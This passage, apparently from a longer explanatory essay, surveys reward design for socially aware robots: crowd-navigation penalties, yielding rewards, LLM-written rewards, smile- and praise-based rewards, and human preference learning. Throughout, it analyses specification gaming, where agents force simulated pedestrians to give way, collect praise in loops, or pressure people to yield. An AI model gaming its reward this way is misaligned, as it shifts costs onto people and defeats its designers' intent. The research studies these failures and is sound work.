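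Pohland and colleagues made the discomfort distance depend on how unpredictable each pedestrian is. Their simulated pedestrians followed ORCA, a standard rule for steering around others without colliding, mixed with varying amounts of random movement. A small network learned to estimate the random share, ρ, from each pedestrian's movements, and they set the discomfort distance to ρ + 0.2 metres, which gives 0.7 metres for someone whose movement is half random.

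They then ran 100 scenarios with pedestrians following a mixture of rules, two of which the robot had not seen in training. Total collisions fell from 153 to 28 (82%), and the time spent in people's personal space fell from 17% to 10.8%. But most of the drop in collisions came from the training crowd. A version trained among the erratic pedestrians, but with the old reward and no estimate of ρ, collided only 39 times. Adding the estimate alone raised collisions to 84, and adding the new reward as well lowered them to 28.

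Here, a person's departure from ORCA is the proxy for needing more room. ORCA pedestrians never stop walking, so the robot treats a person who stands still as unpredictable and keeps further away. Pohland and colleagues confirmed on a real wheeled robot that it kept further from people who stood or stopped, but they did not ask those people what they thought of it. They note that the approach is less effective in tight spaces, where the robot can't keep the extra distance.

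That is common in this field. Kabir and Mysorewala surveyed more than 100 systems and found no standard measures of social behaviour, and far more technical than human-centred evaluation.

### Speed, direction and crowding

A distance penalty is the same whether a robot rolls slowly past someone or races towards them. One fix is to penalise *relative velocity*, the speed at which the robot and a person are approaching each other. Maddumage and colleagues proposed such a reward in 2025, and Soualhi and colleagues tested it against three alternatives: no social term, a distance-based reward and a new reward of their own. Their tests used two existing navigation networks in simulated crowds of 15 people.

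In a corridor, the effect of the relative-velocity reward depended on the network. Compared with using no social term, it raised the success rate from 60% to 77% with one network but lowered it from 72% to 59% with the other. Closing speed is also an incomplete proxy for comfort, since a robot that follows right behind someone at their walking pace isn't closing in.

CALF, the system in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (July 2026), keeps a distance penalty but multiplies it by 1 + v/v_max, where v is the robot's speed and v_max its top speed. At top speed the penalty per second is twice what it would be at a standstill. The robot still gets a smaller total penalty by hurrying past a standing person, because it spends less time nearby. Passing at half of top speed takes twice as long as at top speed, so the total penalty is 1.5 times as large (1.5 × 2 compared with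 2 × 1).

CALF's comfort distance of 0.5 metres is also smaller than it looks, because it is measured to the pedestrian's centre. The simulated pedestrian has a radius of 0.4 metres and the robot 0.2 metres. If the measurement starts from the robot's centre, as it appears to in another part of the reward, the penalty begins only after the two outlines overlap. The simulator permits the overlap because it registers collisions with pedestrians' shoes, not their bodies.

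The new reward from Soualhi and colleagues surrounds each person with a penalty field, built from four overlapping rings that correspond to Hall's zones. The computer adds up everyone's fields and takes a weighted average over the area within 5 metres of the robot, which gives a number, C, between 0 and 1. At each step the robot receives a reward of −15 × (C now − C one step earlier).

In simulation, this reward gave the best overall results on comfort. With one network, in a scene where people crossed a circle, the smallest gap to a person averaged 0.65 metres, up from 0.48 with no social term. Time in the intimate zone fell from 3.8% to 1.4%, and the journey took about half a second longer. But the comfort figures cover only runs in which the robot reached its goal, so they exclude the 20% to 23% of corridor runs that ended in a collision with a person even with the new reward.

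The formula is nearly a potential-based term with Φ = −15C, but it omits γ. The robot loses points as it approaches people and regains most of them as it moves away. With γ at 0.99, it does not regain about 0.15 × C points per step, or any penalty still outstanding when the run ends. The lasting penalty for crowding people is therefore at most 0.15 points per step, compared with 10 points for reaching the goal. The rest of the term can change how the robot learns but not which policy is best. The experiments do not separate these two effects, so it is hard to say whether the robots were more considerate because the best policy had changed or because training had led them to a different policy.

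The proxy has also changed. The weights in the average fall off so slowly that a point 1 metre from the robot counts 96% as much as one at its centre. C therefore measures how crowded the area is more than how close the nearest person is. This fits the sample runs, where the robots took wide arcs around the crowd.

Walking direction was harder to include. Non-learning planners often use a field aligned with the direction a person is walking. When Soualhi and colleagues put such a field into the reward, time in the intimate zone rose from 1.4% to 4.1% with one network and from 2.3% to 5.1% with the other, and neither robot learned to favour passing in front or behind. They attribute this to the penalty changing too abruptly whenever a pedestrian turned, which made it difficult to learn from. Increasing the weight of the simpler, round field gave people more room, but too much weight lowered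 the success rate because the robots began to avoid gaps they could have used. Soualhi and colleagues leave a study of people's own preferences to future work.

### Rewarding a robot for giving way

CALF also rewards *yielding*, which means stopping for a pedestrian who is in the way. The reward applies when someone is inside a quarter-circle in front of the robot with a radius of 1.5 metres. An urgency score, u, rises from 0 at the edge of this zone to 1 at the robot's centre:

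u = (1.5 − distance to the nearest person in the zone) / 1.5

The robot earns 0.1 × u points per step if it is moving at 0.1 metres per second or less, and loses 0.1 × u × its speed if it is moving faster. While anyone is in the zone, the robot doesn't get its usual bonus for driving fast, so that the bonus can't outweigh the reward for stopping.

This reward handles a case that a distance penalty misses, because the robot has to react well before it gets close. But it also rewards the robot for standing still, and the formula is the same whether a person is crossing or just standing there. If two people are chatting 0.75 metres in front of a stationary robot, the robot receives 0.05 points per step and loses 0.02 to a fixed penalty, for a net gain of 0.03. Over a full run of 500 steps (75 seconds), it gains 15 points before discounting. The penalty for running out of time is 9 points, which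 leaves the robot 6 points ahead. The best policies in training averaged about 18 to 20 points per run, so waiting is a poor substitute for reaching the goal, but it scores higher than trying and failing.

The trained robot avoided this problem, running out of time in only 0.7% of simulated runs. The measure of yielding was more misleading than the reward. It records how often the robot is stopped when someone is in the zone, and the Dynamic Window Approach scored 64.5% to CALF's 32.4%. But that planner also ran out of time in 20.1% of runs, and CALF's developers suspect that some of its apparent yielding was freezing.

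CALF's own score means it kept moving in about two-thirds of the steps when someone was in front of it. Two other learning algorithms, with the same network and reward, produced robots that yielded only 14.8% and 5.2% of the time. The developers also tried CALF on a small wheeled robot indoors with five or six people walking about. It usually steered around them early and stopped only when they blocked every way past. The paper includes no ratings from the walkers.

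### Letting a language model write the reward

Choosing all these terms and weights by hand is slow, so some researchers use language models instead. In *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes reward functions as short computer programs, then revises and combines them over many rounds. The first rounds involve no training. The system checks whether each candidate ranks a set of recorded journeys in the same order as a fixed rule, which puts success first, then progress, then collisions. In later rounds, the system trains small simulated robots, then full-sized simulated ones, and gives the results to the language model so that it can improve its programs.

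The table compares the final reward with a hand-written one for the same network, CrowdNav++. In the harder setting, simulated people vary in size and speed and may change destination on the way. Intrusion is the share of time the robot spends where people are about to walk.

| Setting and reward | Success | Collisions | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
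| Harder, EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| Easier, hand-written | 94.0% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Easier, EvoNav | 95.6% | 4.0% | 8.9% |

The robots reached their goals more often and hit fewer people, but spent two to three times as long getting in people's way. Two other methods that use language models, Eureka and CARD, also produced much more intrusion than the hand-written reward, at 7% to 8%, so the problem is probably not specific to EvoNav.

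The cause may be how candidate rewards are compared. The first rule ignores personal space, so a reward that neglects it is not penalised in the early rounds. In later rounds the language model does receive figures for intrusion and distance, but these evidently counted for less than success. EvoNav spares the designer from choosing a discomfort distance, but the designer must still decide how to score the rewards. That score is also a proxy, and anything missing from it can disappear from the robot's behaviour.

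A program can also contain ordinary mistakes. The starting example that Zhao and colleagues print for the language model is meant to reward progress towards the goal, but the printed formula ignores the goal's position. It subtracts the length of the robot's last step from its previous distance from the starting point and doubles the result. A robot that drove 5 metres in the wrong direction and stopped would then earn 10 points at every step, as much as for reaching the goal. The formula was evidently repaired or replaced in later rounds, since the final robots do reach their goals. There was no comparable reason to repair the neglect of personal space, because Zhao and colleagues judge the rewards mainly by success, collisions and time-outs, and list intrusion among the secondary results.

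## Robots that score well by making people give way

A distance penalty depends on the gap between a robot and a person, regardless of which one moved to create it. A robot can therefore avoid the penalty by driving straight at people, as long as they get out of its way, which simulated pedestrians usually do.

### Why simulated pedestrians step aside

Many crowd simulators, including the one behind CrowdNav++, move their pedestrians with ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance). At each time step, a pedestrian checks whether its velocity and a neighbour's would soon lead to a collision. If so, it works out the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision and makes half of that change, leaving the other half to the neighbour. This split is fair if the neighbour also follows ORCA.

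A robot trained by reward doesn't have to make its share of the change. If it drives straight on, about half of the change is still needed at the next step, and the pedestrian makes half of that. In the simplest case, after four steps the pedestrian has made 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 of the change, or about 94%, and the robot has made none.

ORCA can't always make up for a neighbour who does nothing to avoid a collision. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a robot following ORCA reached its goal in 99% of runs when the pedestrians did their half of the avoiding, but in only 43% when they ignored it. It collided in the other 57%. That robot had to dodge a whole crowd that ignored it, though, while each pedestrian in a crowd with one pushy robot has only one uncooperative neighbour.

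### What pushing through is worth

Chen and colleagues used a reward much like JESSI's, with the same one point for arriving and the same discomfort distance, but the penalty for a collision is only 0.25 points. They discount rewards by a factor of 0.9 for each second of delay, if the robot's preferred speed is 1 metre per second. Their best robot took 10.46 seconds on average and earned 0.342 points when pedestrians ignored it. Discounting reduces a point received after 10.46 seconds to about 0.33, so the score of a robot that avoids collisions depends mostly on how soon it arrives.

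Suppose such a robot is 8 seconds from its goal and a pedestrian is about to cross its path. The robot can wait 2 seconds or drive straight on.

| What happens | Robot's total |
|---|---|
| The robot drives on, and the pedestrian steps aside and leaves more than 20 cm | 0.43 |
| The robot waits for the pedestrian to cross | 0.35 |
| The robot drives on, and hits the pedestrian after 4 seconds | −0.16 |

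Driving on scores highest if the pedestrian moves. The formula has no term for the pedestrian's lost time, so the robot would score 0.43 whether the pedestrian lost half a second or half a minute. By the test in the first section, this is specification gaming, because the bad behaviour scores higher than the intended behaviour.

On the same figures, if a share p of pedestrians fail to step aside, the average reward for driving on is 0.43 × (1 − p) − 0.16 × p. This falls below the 0.35 for not pushing only when p is above about 14%, or one pedestrian in seven.

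A heavier collision penalty lowers that threshold. In *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020) gave the robot 10 points for arriving and 2 for each metre of progress, and deducted 20 for a collision. With four steps per second and γ at 0.99, the threshold for the same encounter is about 3%, or one pedestrian in thirty. But if every simulated pedestrian steps aside in time, p is zero, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

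### Making the robot invisible

The usual fix is to change the simulated pedestrians rather than the reward. In the *invisible robot* setting, they still avoid each other but walk as if the robot were not there. A robot that drives at them will hit them and lose points, so it has to learn to do all the dodging.

Chen and colleagues were already using this setting in 2018 as a "clean testbed" for checking whether the robot could anticipate people's movements without affecting them. Liu and colleagues seem to have been the first to present it as a guard against pushing. They wrote in 2020 that it prevents an "extremely aggressive policy" in which the robot makes everyone yield and still earns a high reward. They repeated the explanation almost word for word in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced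 CrowdNav++.

Later papers also made the robot invisible to the simulated people, for the same reason. Zhou and Garcke (2024), in *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs*, did so to keep the robot from learning to head too directly for its goal and get too close to people. Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, wrote that the setting prevents behaviour in which the robot "inappropriately forces humans to yield". Both papers used the reward from 2018. Researchers have therefore known about the exploit for at least six years, and have mostly dealt with it by training robots among simulated people who can't be made to give way.

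### Training in both settings

Few experiments compare the two settings directly. Chen and colleagues ran their systems in both, with these results:

| System | Success, people ignore robot | Success, people react | Time, people ignore robot | Time, people react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 43% | 99% | 10.86 s | 12.29 s |
| CADRL | 78% | 94% | 10.80 s | 10.82 s |
| LSTM-RL | 95% | 98% | 11.82 s | 11.29 s |
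| LM-SARL (their own) | 100% | 100% | 10.46 s | 10.59 s |

If the learned systems had been forcing their way through, they should have been clearly faster among people who reacted to the robot than among people who ignored it. Only LSTM-RL was, by about half a second. This counts against the idea that any robot trained among ORCA pedestrians will learn to force its way through. However, Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for close passes in the setting where people ignored the robot, which made it easier to be fast there. Their own system also began training by imitating 3,000 runs of ORCA, so it started out doing its share of the dodging. They measured discomfort only among people who reacted, so we can't tell from the table whether intrusion changed.

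In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same system separately in each setting, then tested each version in both.

| Training | Test among people who ignore the robot | Test among people who react |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore the robot | 96.9% success, 2.9% collisions | 99.9% success, 0.1% collisions |
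| People react | 50.5% success, 49.5% collisions | 99.1% success, 0.9% collisions |

The two versions are hard to tell apart around people who react to them, but when people stop moving out of the way, the version that relied on them to do so collides in half of its runs.

Even a perfectly fair robot relies on people to do half of the work of avoiding collisions, so relying on them to move is not quite the same as bullying them. ORCA, which splits that work evenly, gives a rough baseline. In the same paper, an ORCA robot collided in 27.5% of runs among people who ignored it, compared with 49.5% for the trained robot. This suggests that the trained robot had been leaving more than half of the work to pedestrians, but the two robots differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

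The trained robot also had a limit on how far it could intrude on the areas around people's present and predicted positions. It still relied on people to move out of its way, perhaps because those areas move with people who jump aside. Yao and colleagues gave no times or intrusion rates for this comparison, so it is unclear how much time the robot gained this way.

### What the patch costs

A robot trained while invisible to the people around it has never seen a person slow down to let it pass or step left because it stepped right. Li and Garcke (2026) also made the robot invisible in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, to stop it from exploiting people's cooperation, and they accept that this does not fully capture real interactions between humans and robots. Most people will react to such a robot when it works among them, and it has had no practice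 responding to those reactions.

In the tests by Yao and colleagues, this did no visible harm. Among people who react to the robot, the one trained while invisible had fewer collisions than the one trained with such people. Yao and colleagues argue that training for the worst case is more robust because real crowds are mixed, and someone looking at a phone may not notice a robot. They also put the robot on a large outdoor terrace. When one person walked across its path, it slowed down, turned and passed behind them.

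A robot that expects nobody to make room may wait for a gap that people would have opened for it, or take a long way round. The robot and a person may also keep stepping to the same side as they try to let each other pass, which Zhou and colleagues call the "reciprocal dance". These problems would appear in journey times, detours and the number of hesitations, but not in success or collision rates.

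The patch also does not prevent other shortcuts. CrowdNav++ had no walls around its 12-by-12-metre field, so the robot could leave the field and go round the crowd. Li and Garcke found that it did so in 16.1% of CrowdNav++'s successful runs. When they added walls and retrained the system, its success rate fell from 87.0% to about 74.5%. It is debatable whether leaving the field was bad behaviour, because going round a crowd is considerate if there is space, and an ORCA robot, which has no reward to game, left the field in 31.8% of its successful runs. The fault was in the benchmark, which was supposed to measure how robots move through crowds.

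One compromise is to train the robot among pedestrians who give way and others who ignore it. In the invented encounter above, the robot would learn to wait if more than one pedestrian in seven ignored it. This works only if the robot can't tell who is paying attention. If it can, it may learn to wait for people looking at their phones and push past those who have seen it.

Another approach is to penalise the robot for being where somebody is about to walk. In CrowdNav++, Liu and colleagues subtracted 10 points if the robot overlapped a person's predicted position one step ahead, 5 for two steps ahead, and so on, halving each time. A version without predictions spent 16.1% of its time in people's way, compared with 7.0% for a version that used them. Among people who react to the robot, this would penalise the attempt to push through, since the robot has to head into someone's path before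 they give way. But the predictions cover only five steps, or 1.25 seconds, so the robot would avoid the penalty if a person saw it coming and changed course earlier than that.

### Influence that nobody programmed

The crowd researchers treat pushing as a fault to design out, but another group of roboticists studies it under the name *influence* and often considers it useful.

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, define a robot's policy as influential if it earns more reward than the robot's original policy would and changes how the person behaves. A policy can meet this definition whether the person gains or loses.

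A robot can influence people this way even if no one designed it to. It uses a model to predict how a person will respond to each possible plan, then chooses the plan that gives it the highest total reward. If cutting in front of someone makes them slow down, and this raises the robot's total reward, the robot cuts in.

*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) had already described this effect. A robot arm built a tower of blocks alongside a person and was rewarded when the two towers matched. It also received more reward for blocks it could easily reach. The arm could increase its total reward by adapting to the person, or by getting the person to choose blocks that were convenient for the arm. The reward had no term for influence, which according to Parekh and Losey "emerges naturally" as the robot tries to increase its reward.

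This is harmless for a tower of blocks. The 2025 paper includes an experiment closer to the crowd simulators, in which eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a small drone flew across their path. The drone's reward was its forward speed, minus 10 for a collision, so it scored highest when the person waited.

Sagheb and colleagues compared two ways of controlling the drone, over 25 crossings each. The first assumed that the person also wanted to move fast but faced a penalty of 100 for a collision, ten times the drone's. Under this assumption, the person was likely to give way, but in practice the drone backed off whenever the person came within a fixed distance. Participants appeared to learn this and insisted on going first more often, although the increase in the drone's reversing time was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

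The second method added a reward for keeping the person unsure of what the drone was trying to do. The drone switched at random between a bold mode, in which it backed off only at close range, and a cautious one. It spent significantly less time reversing than it did under the first method, and Sagheb and colleagues conclude that the second method consistently led the participants to yield over the 25 crossings.

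This shows that a reward for speed can lead a drone to pressure real people, but the designers of the more successful drone had also rewarded it for being hard to read. Reversing time is also an indirect measure of yielding, because it depends partly on the distance at which the drone is set to back off. The experimenters did not report how long the participants waited.

In two driving experiments, the reward subtracted the human driver's speed, so the only aim was to slow people down. In the first, 45 people online and 10 at a steering wheel each met a simulated autonomous car 36 times. The car slowed them down at first, but by the end they had learned to ignore or avoid it. In the second, a controller that accounted for people adapting kept slowing 20 drivers down over 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection. The drivers found it less predictable than the alternatives and felt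 that they changed their own driving more. Simulated pedestrians that follow ORCA or ignore the robot don't adapt over repeated meetings, so crowd simulators can't show how people's responses to a robot change with experience.

### Coordination or a cost passed on

Sagheb and colleagues argue that influencing people is inevitable and often necessary. An autonomous car that never nudges into a lane may never get to merge. They add that if a car always yields, people may start to drive aggressively around it. The same could happen to a delivery robot trained while invisible to the people around it, once people on its route learn that it always gives way. People influence each other like this all the time, for instance when two people meet at a doorway and one steps forward while the other waits.

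The objection is that the robot's reward counts only its own time. A person at a doorway can usually see whether the other person is carrying something heavy or is in a hurry, and lets that decide who goes first. The drone's reward gave it no reason to wait in such cases. Sagheb and colleagues share some of this concern, and warn that cars which repeatedly merge in front of people may make those people drive more aggressively, which would affect everyone else on the road too. Their results are also worrying because the controllers that kept their influence longest were the ones that people found hard to predict or that were designed to be so, whereas Zhou and colleagues treat predictable movement as part of what makes a robot comfortable to be near.

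Both sides could be right about different manoeuvres, and measuring how much time other people lose would help to distinguish those manoeuvres. The usual measures (success, journey time, path length, intrusion and distance) can't do this because they all describe the robot's journey, and a robot that makes people scatter may do well on every one of them.

Sagheb and colleagues mention several existing ways to measure influence, one of which is to check whether a person would behave differently if the robot were removed. Simulators make this easy, because the invisible setting already provides the comparison. A researcher could run the same trained robot twice with the same starting positions and the same random choices, once with people who see it and once with people who don't. In the second run, everyone walks as they would have without the robot. The delay imposed on person i is then

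Dᵢ = (time to reach the goal when the robot is visible) − (time when it is invisible)

and the detour is the same difference in distance walked. In CrowdNav++, where people get a new goal as soon as they reach one, the researcher could count goals reached instead.

The total delay that an ORCA pedestrian would cause on the same journey is a fairer standard for the robot than zero delay, because even a considerate walker delays other people a little. Suppose the robot arrives 2 seconds sooner than that pedestrian would. If it adds half a second to other people's total delay, the robot and the people around it save 1.5 seconds overall, and the manoeuvre looks like coordination. If it instead delays three people by an extra second each, the robot saves 2 seconds but the others lose 3.

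A robot can reduce total delay while dividing it unfairly. If a drone saves 2 seconds at each of 25 crossings and the same person loses 1 second every time, total delay falls by 25 seconds, but that person never gets to go first. A record of who yields to whom would show this. Delay is also a poor measure of fright, since someone who jumps out of a robot's way may lose only half a second. A designer has to ask people whether the robot frightened them.

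## Rewards learned from human approval and reactions

People's reactions can also be the reward. A robot trained this way might learn manners that nobody has managed to write as a formula, such as when a stranger would welcome a handshake. Some designers detect the reactions with sensors. Others have a trainer press keys for praise and blame, or ask people which of two clips they prefer and train a reward model on the answers.

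### A handshake worth one point

In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues put Pepper, a humanoid robot, in places such as a cafeteria, a department reception and several common rooms. At each step Pepper could wait, look towards someone, wave or offer a handshake. It earned 1 point if a touch sensor under the glove on its right hand registered a touch, and lost 0.1 points for a handshake that nobody took. Waiting, looking and waving earned nothing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) counts this among the pioneering uses of deep reinforcement learning in the field.

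Pepper spent about four hours a day among people for 14 days and took 13,938 steps. Three volunteers then looked at images of new scenes and judged whether Pepper's choices were right. The published accuracy is 95.3%, but this seems to count each of the four actions separately. The other published rates imply that Pepper chose the right action in 90.7% of scenes, which is still a good result. It waited when people were carrying things or working on a laptop, and it didn't offer its hand to someone taking its picture.

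The penalty for a failed handshake determines how readily the robot offers its hand. If a successful handshake earns a reward of 1, a failed one incurs a penalty of c, and the robot looks only one step ahead, an offer has positive expected reward when the chance of success is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is about 9% with a penalty of 0.1 and 50% with a penalty of 1. With no penalty, any chance of success justifies an offer, and Qureshi and colleagues found that Pepper then always tried to shake hands. At a penalty of 1 it was reluctant to try. They describe this as a change from amiable to rude, although repeatedly offering a hand to people carrying full trays is not very polite either. A penalty of 0.1 did best of the five they tested. Even here, the designers chose by hand how many refusals cancel out one handshake, which is ten at this penalty.

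Pepper also learned to get people's attention. In one sequence, two people came into view, and Pepper looked at them, waved, and then got a handshake. Waving earned no reward itself, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a handshake a few steps later was worth almost as much as an immediate one. Like the drone, Pepper learned to influence people, but here the designers wanted it to.

The weakness of this reward is that the sensor registers touch rather than greeting. *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018), which used the same robot and the same four actions, describes Pepper as grabbing whatever object caused the touch, "hopefully the person's hand". A robot with more freedom of movement could plausibly earn points by pressing its palm against a table, though Qureshi and colleagues report nothing like it. Many people will also shake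 a hand that is held out to them because refusing feels awkward. Pepper earned the same point for a reluctant handshake as for a warm one, and the volunteers who judged its choices were not the people it had greeted.

### Points for a smile

Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, proposed reading faces and voices instead. Kingsford looked for social abilities that people seem to be born with and settled on four signals: simple facial expressions, emotion in the voice, touch, and the fact that somebody is interacting with the robot at all. The first version of this Social Reward Function leaves out touch, because some robot bodies might invite more of it than others. At each step the reward is

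r = k_face (w_face · x_face) + k_voice (w_voice · x_voice)

x lists how strongly the software detects each emotion, and w lists how much each emotion counts towards the reward. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and the two k's set the balance between face and voice. The program also gives a reward when somebody is present, which the printed formula omits.

Suppose a robot receives 0.8 points for each second a person shows happiness, −0.6 for each second they show anger, and nothing otherwise. These weights are invented, and future rewards are discounted by γ = 0.99 per second. If the robot hands over a parcel and the recipient smiles for five seconds and leaves, it earns about 3.9 points. If it first tells jokes that keep the recipient smiling for a minute, it earns about 36 points before delivering the parcel. Adding a reward for the recipient's presence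 would widen the gap, because the recipient leaves once they have the parcel.

Kingsford names two possible exploits of this kind, surprising people continually and making them laugh nervously, and leaves the defence against them to future research. Both are untested predictions, because pandemic restrictions prevented any trial with a robot.

The evidence for the function comes from 437 ten-second YouTube clips of people, each labelled with how much a robot should be rewarded for having caused the scene. The function's correlation with the labels was 0.49, so it accounts for about a quarter of their variation. The face software identified the right emotion 69% of the time for people it had not seen in training, and the voice software only about a third of the time. Most of the serious errors were on neutral clips in which somebody spoke heatedly, such as one where the software classified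 a comedian's aggressive delivery as anger.

A person doing hard exercise may grimace throughout and be glad of it afterwards. Kingsford argues that the robot will still encourage the exercise, because it leads to more happiness later and training maximises the long-run total. This depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a smile ten minutes from now counts for about 0.2% as much as a smile now, so a physiotherapy robot would earn more reward by letting the patient rest. To be rewarded for the later benefit, the robot would also need to have its camera on the patient's face when the benefit showed.

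### Praise and blame at the press of a key

A trainer who deliberately rates the robot avoids some of this guesswork. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches the agent and presses one key for praise and another for blame. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe how it works:

1. TAMER spreads each key press over the agent's most recent actions, because people take a moment to react. In one experiment a press counted towards what the agent had done between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier.
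2. It fits a model that predicts how much praise or blame each action would receive in each state.
3. It chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback.

The third step does not count future rewards. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a study that brings trainers' facial expressions into TAMER, describes this as setting the discount factor γ to 0. TAMER therefore relies on trainers to consider an action's long-term effects when they rate it, according to *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), which reports that TAMER faltered in a small simulation where the feedback covered only the immediate reward.

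This puts a lot of work on trainers, who must in effect approve every move. It would be easier to tell the agent the goal and let it plan, but that requires a γ close to 1. A γ that high causes trouble because people are generous with praise. Knox and Stone reviewed data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car. Over the session, 45 gave more praise than blame, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than blame.

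Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call loops of behaviour that earn a net positive reward *positive circuits*. Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to carry a tray to a guest. The trainer gives 1 point for each step towards the guest, takes away half a point for a step back, and gives 5 points when the tray arrives, which ends the run. When the robot is one step away, it can step back and then forward again to gain half a point, and it can keep repeating this without ending the run.

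| Discount factor | Hand over the tray | Step back and forward for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 24.6 |

The robot starts circling once γ is above about 0.95. The bicycle and the greeting robot had the same problem, but here nobody wrote down the reward, which came from a trainer who said "good" a lot.

### What happened when agents planned ahead

Knox and Stone first tested this with the simulated car, which must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They froze models of 19 past trainers' feedback and trained new agents on each with different discount factors (γ). All 19 models produced the worst possible result, an agent that never reached the top, when γ was 1, and 18 did when γ was 0.99. The failed agents collected more predicted praise than the successful ones, so this is specification gaming by the first section's test.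 Knox and Stone watched five of the agents, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

Those trainers had taught an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to one that also considered future reward. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, with γ set at one of five values from 0 to 1. Success fell as γ rose. At every value, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than any of those that did. Of the 42 feedback models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who had given more blame than praise.

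Some trainers seem to have noticed this. When γ was 0.99 or 1, most punished more than they praised, and a trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect. Training a robot mostly by punishment may work, but it isn't how people prefer to teach.

Knox and Stone then changed the task so that a robot that reached the water went straight back to the start and could keep earning praise. With this change, robots with γ at 0.99 did about as well as short-sighted ones and learned something more useful. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots with γ at 0.99 found another way to the water, but none of those with γ below 0.9 did.

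The fix worked in a maze small enough for the robot to recalculate the value of every cell many times per second. In larger settings, agents mostly update their estimates for places near them. When Knox and Stone imposed this limit, the median robot took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 without it. They attribute this to praise making familiar places look better than unexplored ones, so the robot stays where it has already been praised.

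### Praise as payment or as a message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) argue in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that trainers use rewards and punishments to communicate which actions are right, rather than to reinforce behaviour. On this view, "good dog" means "that was the right move", and a learner that tries to accumulate praise has misunderstood the trainer.

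In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 39 people rated single moves by virtual dogs that were supposed to follow a garden path into a house. The feedback ranged from a mild shock to a few treats. Participants were also asked which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would find worth having, and their answers were used to identify loops of moves that would be rewarding overall. The feedback from 36 of the 39 people contained at least one such loop. In a later experiment, a dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row. People gradually praised it less for the steps along the way, but they never stopped.

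In the most direct test, 180 people each trained a dog controlled by one of six learning programs. Four of the programs maximised the feedback, and two treated it as evidence about which behaviour the trainer had in mind. People taught all of the dogs to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence reliably went into the house. The others went back and forth collecting praise. Ho and colleagues found no sign that trainers cut their praise when a dog exploited it. In the maze, by contrast, trainers of far-sighted robots did begin to give negative feedback, perhaps because they had only two keys and the robot was obviously making no progress.

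This problem would be hard to avoid when teaching manners, because most polite acts are things a robot does on the way to finishing some other task. A trainer who praises a robot for holding a door, letting someone pass and saying good morning has rewarded three things that the robot could repeat without ever finishing its errand. The robot could avoid this by treating praise as a message about what the trainer wants, but it would then need a list of behaviours the trainer might have in mind. The dogs had only nine tiles to walk on, yet one of the programs had to consider 2,592 possible policies. A robot in a café would need some other way to narrow down the possibilities.

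Praise may also depend on features unrelated to a robot's behaviour, such as its face. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, half of them failures. A tablet on the robot displayed either a cute face, with large eyes set low like a baby's, or a plain one, with small eyes set high. On average, people gave the cute face 2.65 times as much praise as criticism, and the plain face 1.71 times as much. The difference was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.061), so the result is at most suggestive.

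Eggers and colleagues also tried a version of TAMER that randomly turns some praise into criticism when a trainer has been too generous. This version did better than ordinary TAMER in a small simulated world. But it detects undeserved praise by comparing the praise with a reward from the environment. If such a reward existed for manners, there would be little need for a trainer.

### Choosing between two clips

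People find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a consistent score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method based on this. A person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict the person's choices. The agent trains on the rewards this model assigns while the comparisons continue. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

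The reward model gives every step a number. If R(A) is the total for clip A and R(B) the total for clip B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

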